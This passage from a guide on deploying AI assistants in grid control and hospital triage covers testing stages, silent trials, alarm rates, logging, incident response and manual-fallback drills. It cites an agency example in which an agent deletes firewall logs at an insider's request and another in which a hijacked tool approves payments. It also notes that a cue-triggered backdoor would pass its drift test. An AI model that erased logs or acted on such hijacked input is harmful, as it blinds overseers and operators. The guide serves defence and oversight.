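Moving from reading to recommending requires the least evidence, because a person still carries out the action. For this step, the distributor can reuse the test on past faults it used to choose a model. Before letting the assistant act within limits, the distributor should run a longer trial in which the assistant records what it would have done while engineers still make every decision.

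The operator can calculate a minimum length for that trial. If none of *n* recommendations is harmful, the operator can be 95% confident that the true rate of harmful recommendations is below about 3/*n*.

- To show a rate below 0.1%, the distributor needs 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000 recommendations without a harmful one.
- To show a rate below 0.01%, it needs 30,000.

If the distributor has 300 routine faults a month, the first target takes ten months and the second more than eight years. Few models stay in service for eight years, and a new version may behave differently enough that the count must restart. The distributor therefore can't use a clean record to justify letting the assistant act freely on the grid. It needs outside limits to contain the errors that the trial was too short to reveal.

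A trial in ordinary conditions also reveals little about how the assistant would behave under attack. The distributor should add false log entries and sensor readings to a test copy of the system and see what the assistant proposes. Its staff should then use the assistant's own credentials to send forbidden commands and confirm that the equipment refuses them. They also need to show that they can quickly reverse every permitted action. NCSC wants a named senior person to own the risk of each new connection, and that person should approve the extra authority in writing.

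With this evidence, the distributor could reasonably let its assistant close a few remote switches on lines where no crew is working. The hospital group could let its assistant move patients up the triage queue, but would need to cap how many it moves each hour. Every patient who moves up makes others wait longer, so an attacker could delay a heart attack patient by marking twenty patients with sprained ankles as urgent.

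## Testing, monitoring and keeping the service running without AI

Before an assistant advises on live equipment or real patients, the operator should find out how it fails by testing it where failure does no harm. Once it is in use, staff have to notice when it goes wrong and be able to carry on without it.

### Four stages before live use

In the December 2025 guidance, CISA and ASD's ACSC, the Australian cyber security agency, advise operators to start on infrastructure built for testing. Operators begin with simple simulations because staff can change and repeat them quickly. They then test on realistic non-production systems, including real hardware, before moving the AI system into production for further tests. The table applies this order to the fictional distributor, using example pass marks.

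| Stage | What the distributor does | Example of a pass | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Replays past faults and storms on a computer model of the grid | 95% of plans restore supply, and the grid software stops every unsafe one | Control engineers who did not build the assistant |
| Non-production equipment | Connects the assistant to test copies of the historian and maintenance log | Answers within 20 seconds with thirty faults open, and warns when readings are old or missing | IT and OT security staff |
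| Hardware in a test rig | Feeds simulated currents to real relays and switch controllers | Relays trip normally whatever the assistant suggests, and controllers refuse its credentials | Protection engineers |
| Read-only running | Gives the assistant live data while engineers work without seeing its suggestions | Does as well as in simulation, through at least one storm | Control room manager |

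Engineers call the third stage "hardware in the loop" because a simulator and a real device respond to each other as the grid and the device would. This stage matters little for an assistant that only displays text, but the distributor shouldn't skip it if the assistant will ever close switches.

The distributor should write down the pass marks before it sees any results, and should include limits on side effects as well as accuracy. CISA and ASD's ACSC give the example of a model that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. Collecting its data must not push network use above 80%, false alarms must be rare, and the company counts the project a success only if downtime falls by 25%. The supplier and the project team can present the results, but the people who would have to deal with a failure should decide whether the model passes.

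Thapa and colleagues point out that infrastructure operators have few opportunities to test because their services run continuously. Running a system in read-only mode helps because it needs no shutdown.

### Silent running in hospitals

Hospitals have published the most about read-only running, which they call silent or shadow mode. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a trial at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London. A model on the hospital's premises predicted the length of stay for 1,052 admissions over six months. Clinicians never saw the predictions, and researchers compared them with the actual lengths of stay. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes how an NHS team used a silent phase to choose an AI system's settings and prepare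 its safety case, the written argument that the system is safe to use.

A silent phase should measure more than accuracy. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* adds missing data, response time, differences between patient groups, and how often the model is run on patients it wasn't built for.

Silent running must last long enough to include enough rare cases. Suppose 1% of the fictional hospital group's 1,000 daily emergency patients need treatment within minutes. A week includes only 70 such patients, and even if the assistant ranks all of them correctly, the true share it ranks too low could be as high as 4%. A month includes 300. If the assistant ranks three of those too low, the true share is probably between 0.2% and 2.9%. The group should compare that with how often its nurses rank such patients too low.

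When a nurse and the assistant rank a case differently, someone has to decide which ranking was right. *High Time for Pathology AI* suggests settling such disagreements by expert consensus, further tests or the patient's eventual outcome. The group could ask three senior clinicians to judge the disputed cases without telling them which ranking came from the assistant.

Silent running can't show how nurses would react to the advice or whether it would save them time. So a few nurses should use the assistant under supervision before everyone does, while the group counts how often they overrule it. According to *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, there is no formal guidance on silent trials in healthcare, so the group will have to write its own rules for both phases.

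### Why most alarms are false

A detector can be very accurate and still be wrong most of the time it raises an alarm. Suppose the distributor uses a model to watch transformer readings, and 1 reading in 1,000 comes from a real fault. The model catches 99% of faults and wrongly flags 1% of normal readings. Out of 100,000 readings:

| | Real fault | Normal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 99 | 999 | 1,098 |
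| No alarm | 1 | 98,901 | 98,902 |

Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms are real, or about 9%. Normal readings are so common that false alarms on 1% of them far outnumber the real faults. Catching every fault would raise the share of real alarms only to 9.1%, but cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to about 50%. If the distributor required a second, independent detector with the same accuracy as the first to agree, about 91% of alarms would be real, though the pair would miss two faults in 100 instead of one. The second detector would add almost nothing if it read the same broken sensor as the first.

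False alarms are a bigger problem for security staff because attacks are rarer than faults. If the hospital group's assistant handles 1,000 patients a day and a detector wrongly flags 1% of these cases as attacks, staff get ten false alarms a day. If there is one real attack a year, they would have to investigate about 3,650 false alarms to find it. Normal work should almost never change a model file or cause a blocked connection, so alerts for those events are more useful than alerts for unusual wording.

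### Logs that can explain a bad answer

To investigate a bad answer from other AI systems, staff need the same log of questions, retrieved documents and tool calls that a self-run server needs. They also need the exact output, because Microsoft points out that a model may answer the same prompt differently later. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, also lists the model version, the hidden instructions and an identifier that links one session's records across several systems. Staff should also record which account sent how much outgoing data to which address.

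The assistant needs its own identity in these logs, but an attacker can hide behind that identity. In their May 2026 guidance on AI agents, ASD's ACSC and five partner agencies describe a fictional purchasing agent with broad permissions. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and approves payments through it, and the approvals appear in the log as normal actions by a trusted agent. Each entry should therefore also name the person or program that made the request.

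In another of the agencies' examples, an insider asks an update agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does both. The agencies advise operators to deny agents write access to logs and to hold any request to delete records until a person approves it.

| | Compromise | Drift | Ordinary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it starts | Often suddenly, or after a new document or login | Gradually, or after equipment or patients change | At no particular time |
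| Which answers are wrong | Those that share a source, a cue or a result useful to an attacker | A whole class, such as districts with many new solar panels | Unrelated ones |
| Other traces | Unfamiliar tool calls, blocked connections, altered files | Live data that differs from the test data | Usually none |

Drift is a decline in accuracy as conditions move away from those the model learned from. It can be hard to distinguish from compromise, because an attacker who slowly corrupts the assistant's reference documents also causes a gradual decline. To tell the two apart, the distributor can ask the assistant the same 50 test questions every week, once with a frozen copy of the documents and once with the live ones. Repeating each question a few times reduces the effect of randomness in the model's answers.

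- If only the answers from live documents get worse, someone has changed the documents, by mistake or on purpose.
- If both sets get worse, the fault is in the model, its settings or its server.
- If neither does but engineers are rejecting more suggestions, conditions on the grid have probably changed.

A backdoor that waits for a cue would pass this test.

The distributor also needs a threshold for going back to its old method, as CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend. If engineers normally reject 5 suggestions in 100, chance alone would produce 12 or more rejections in about one of every 230 batches of 100. At 300 faults a month, suspending the assistant whenever a batch reaches 12 rejections would cause a needless suspension about once every six and a half years.

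### What to do when staff suspect the assistant

1. **Cut its access.** Staff disconnect the assistant from its tools and data and return to conventional software or manual work. If engineers ask for a route every three minutes, a half-hour delay means ten more suspect answers.
2. **Save the evidence.** Before anyone repairs or resets the system, staff copy the logs, the reference store, the settings and, where they can, the weights. Staff at the smaller Polish heating plant restored service quickly but erased their controllers' logs in the process.
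3. **Revoke its credentials.** Staff do this on the systems that accept them and also end any sessions already open.
4. **Restore a known good version.** This covers the model, its instructions, its tools and its documents. If a false entry appeared on 3 March and staff noticed it on 20 April, a backup from 1 April would bring it back.
5. **Trace past recommendations.** Staff search the logs for every answer that used the bad source and check what people did with it.
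6. **Test before returning.** The assistant runs silently again until it meets its original pass marks.

Good logs save the most work when staff trace the effects of a false entry. Suppose a false cable limit sat in the maintenance log for seven weeks while the assistant made 500 suggestions. If the assistant's logs record which documents it retrieved, a search might show that 12 suggestions used the entry and that engineers carried out nine of those. Staff can then inspect nine routes instead of reviewing all 500 suggestions. Tracing is harder for the hospital group because a signed note may have become the source for later notes. Its staff have to follow the error through each later note and contact patients whose treatment it may have changed.

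The Coalition for Secure AI makes the incident commander accountable for taking a model offline. That person may be asleep if an incident happens at night, so the nurse or control engineer in charge should be able to do so without asking. Restarting the model can wait until someone more senior decides.

### Who holds the evidence

| | Cloud | Managed on-premises | Self-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs the operator holds | Its application's questions, answers and retrieved documents, if it keeps them | The same, plus its own network traffic | Everything it chose to record |
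| Logs another company holds | Model server, staff access and safety filters | Hardware, firmware and management logins | Few or none |
| Quickest way to cut access | Revoke the application's credential | Block the equipment at the local firewall | Disconnect the server from the network |
| Restoring a good version | Choose an earlier dated model if the provider still offers it | Ask the supplier to reinstall it | Rebuild the server and load verified weights |

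If a cloud customer has told its provider to keep no copies of its questions and answers, as the hospital group should, it can't later get them from the provider as evidence. It has to keep its own record, which creates privacy risks. With managed equipment, blocking the management channel may stop an intruder, but it also prevents the supplier from investigating remotely. AWS's Outposts equipment may lose its logs after seven days without a connection, so before cutting the link, the customer should ask the supplier how to export them.

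An operator that runs its own AI system can respond to an intrusion without waiting for a supplier, but the intruder may have deleted the only logs. Thapa and colleagues warn that unclear responsibility between supplier and operator can delay a response. The contract between them should state who answers the telephone at night and how soon the supplier must hand over its logs.

### Hospitals that lost their computers

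The hospital group also has to plan for an attack that takes down the record system along with the assistant. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 59 studies and collected 316 reports of harm to patients. More than half came from anonymous, unconfirmed Reddit posts, and the total doesn't show how often harm occurs. One of the reviewed studies provides stronger evidence, finding that inpatient deaths rose by 34% to 38% during downtime. Another found that if admitting staff missed an allergy, ward staff were unlikely to discover it later.

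A German psychiatric hospital fared much better after an attack in July 2025. *Prescription Errors in a German Psychiatry Institution following a Cyber Attack* (Eberlein, Manaridou and colleagues, 2026) examined the records of 250 inpatients across two weekends of paper prescribing and the following month. It found two minor copying errors and no delays in treatment. Psychiatric wards depend less on urgent scans and blood tests than an emergency department does, so the hospital group shouldn't expect the same result. But the study suggests paper can work for routine prescribing over a short period.

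General hospitals have coped with computer shutdowns partly by reducing services. *When all computers shut down* reports that Hillel Yaffe Medical Center in Israel stopped all procedures that weren't life-saving, and that ambulances took patients with mild and moderate injuries elsewhere. Staff wrote orders and test results by hand in the first week.

Even a planned outage slows care. *Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* describes a hospital with 1,936 inpatients that shut its main system down from 2:00 to 3:30 in the morning. Staff used a digital backup to issue 22 prescriptions and test orders, which took 18 minutes and 40 seconds on average to carry out. Staff had advance notice and the hour was quiet, so an attack on a Monday morning would probably cause longer delays. Outages also create work after the system returns. In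 *Understanding Antecedents of Nurses' and Physicians' Workaround Behavior Regarding Hospital Information Systems*, staff describe copying their paper notes into the computer after their shifts.

### Whether people keep the skills

Staff who use AI every day may also become worse at working without it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study that measured this directly. Budzyń and colleagues followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. Across 1,443 procedures done without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% in the three months before AI arrived to 22.4% in the three months after. Because the study compared only these two periods, a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the fall.

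The European Society for Organ Transplantation recommends periodic "AI-off" practice in *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*. The distributor could have each engineer work one shift in ten without the assistant and compare how long faults take to resolve with and without it. Work on those shifts would be somewhat slower, but that is a small drawback if the alternative is an engineer who can't plan a route in a storm without the assistant.

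Utilities hold large exercises, but the public accounts give more detail on who took part than on how well they did. More than 370 organisations joined GridEx VIII, the North American grid exercise of November 2025 (American Public Power Association, 2025). An earlier GridEx report recommended that the industry study how to run the basic grid with minimal data and manual methods, which suggests that the industry was not yet confident it could do so (American Public Power Association). EPA held a two-hour national drill for water utilities on 8 July called "A Day without SCADA", with a scenario that also included unreliable internet and telephone services (EPA, 2026).

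CISA now asks operators to plan for much longer than two hours. Its CI Fortify initiative, launched in May 2026, calls on them to prepare to run in isolation "for weeks to months", Cybersecurity Dive reports. A cloud assistant would be unavailable throughout. CISA also wants operators to practise manual work in case isolation fails, according to the American Hospital Association (2026).

A plain set of instructions may be the best preparation. FlaWARN's *Back to Basics* (2022), advice from a Florida water utilities' network, recommends a written procedure for switching the whole plant from SCADA to manual operation. The chief operator should write it so that a new employee alone on a shift could follow it, include photographs and labels, and keep copies beside the equipment. Managers should test staff on it regularly.

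### A timed drill for the hospital group

Suppose each of the four hospitals sees 250 emergency patients a day, about 12 an hour in the daytime. The group runs the drill at one hospital. The extra minutes per patient are guesses, which the group will replace with measurements from the drill.

| Time | What happens | Extra staff | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:30 | The drill lead checks that the department can spare the capacity | Drill lead and a safety nurse | Postpone if patients are already waiting too long |
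| 10:00 | The nurse in charge switches off the assistant | None | Everyone knows within 10 minutes |
| 10:00–14:00 | Staff triage and write notes alone: 48 patients × 5 minutes = 4 hours of extra work | 1 clinician | Triage waits don't rise |
| 14:00–16:00 | Staff also use paper, as if the record system were down: 24 patients × 15 minutes = 6 hours | 3 clinicians | Staff carry out urgent orders within 20 minutes |
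| 16:00–18:00 | Clerks enter the paper notes: 24 patients × 10 minutes = 4 hours | 2 clerks | A second person checks every drug and allergy |

The safety nurse keeps normal access to the records, checks allergies before anyone gives a drug, and can stop the drill at any time. The exercise takes 14 extra staff hours, not counting the time of the nurse and the drill lead.

In a real attack, working on paper would add 250 × 15 minutes, or 62.5 hours of work a day, at each hospital. That is about eight extra eight-hour shifts a day, or 31 across the group. The hospitals couldn't lend each other staff, because they share one record system and would all be short at once. The group therefore needs to decide in advance which appointments it would cancel and which ambulances it would ask to go elsewhere. It should also repeat the drill at night, when the nurse in charge has fewer people to call on.
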